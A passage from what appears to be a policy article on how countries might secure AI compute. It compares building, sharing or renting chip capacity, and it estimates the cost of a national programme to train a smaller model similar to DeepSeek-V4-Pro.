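| Own site with American chips | About $5.1 billion, plus running costs | The chips keep working, but replacements and repairs become difficult |
| Share of an allied site | In proportion to the share | Access depends on the host and the agreement |
| Foreign company's site at home | Little public money | The owner may withdraw service, even though the building stays |
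| Rental abroad for 100 days | $1.0–1.5 billion | An unfinished run stops unless another supplier has room |
| Pre-training a smaller model on rented chips | About $20 million | Finished models remain usable on local chips |

The smaller model in the last row is similar to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and training it takes 2,800 H100s. Singapore has about 20 times that many, and its stock is the smallest of the countries the tracker lists separately. A government without DeepSeek's researchers would probably get a worse model from the same chips, so it should also budget for staff and experiments. Even if the programme cost ten times as much as the final run, it would come to about $200 million, or 0.005% of Britain's GDP. A country can start with a programme of this size to find out whether its developers can use the chips well before deciding whether to commit billions to a site.
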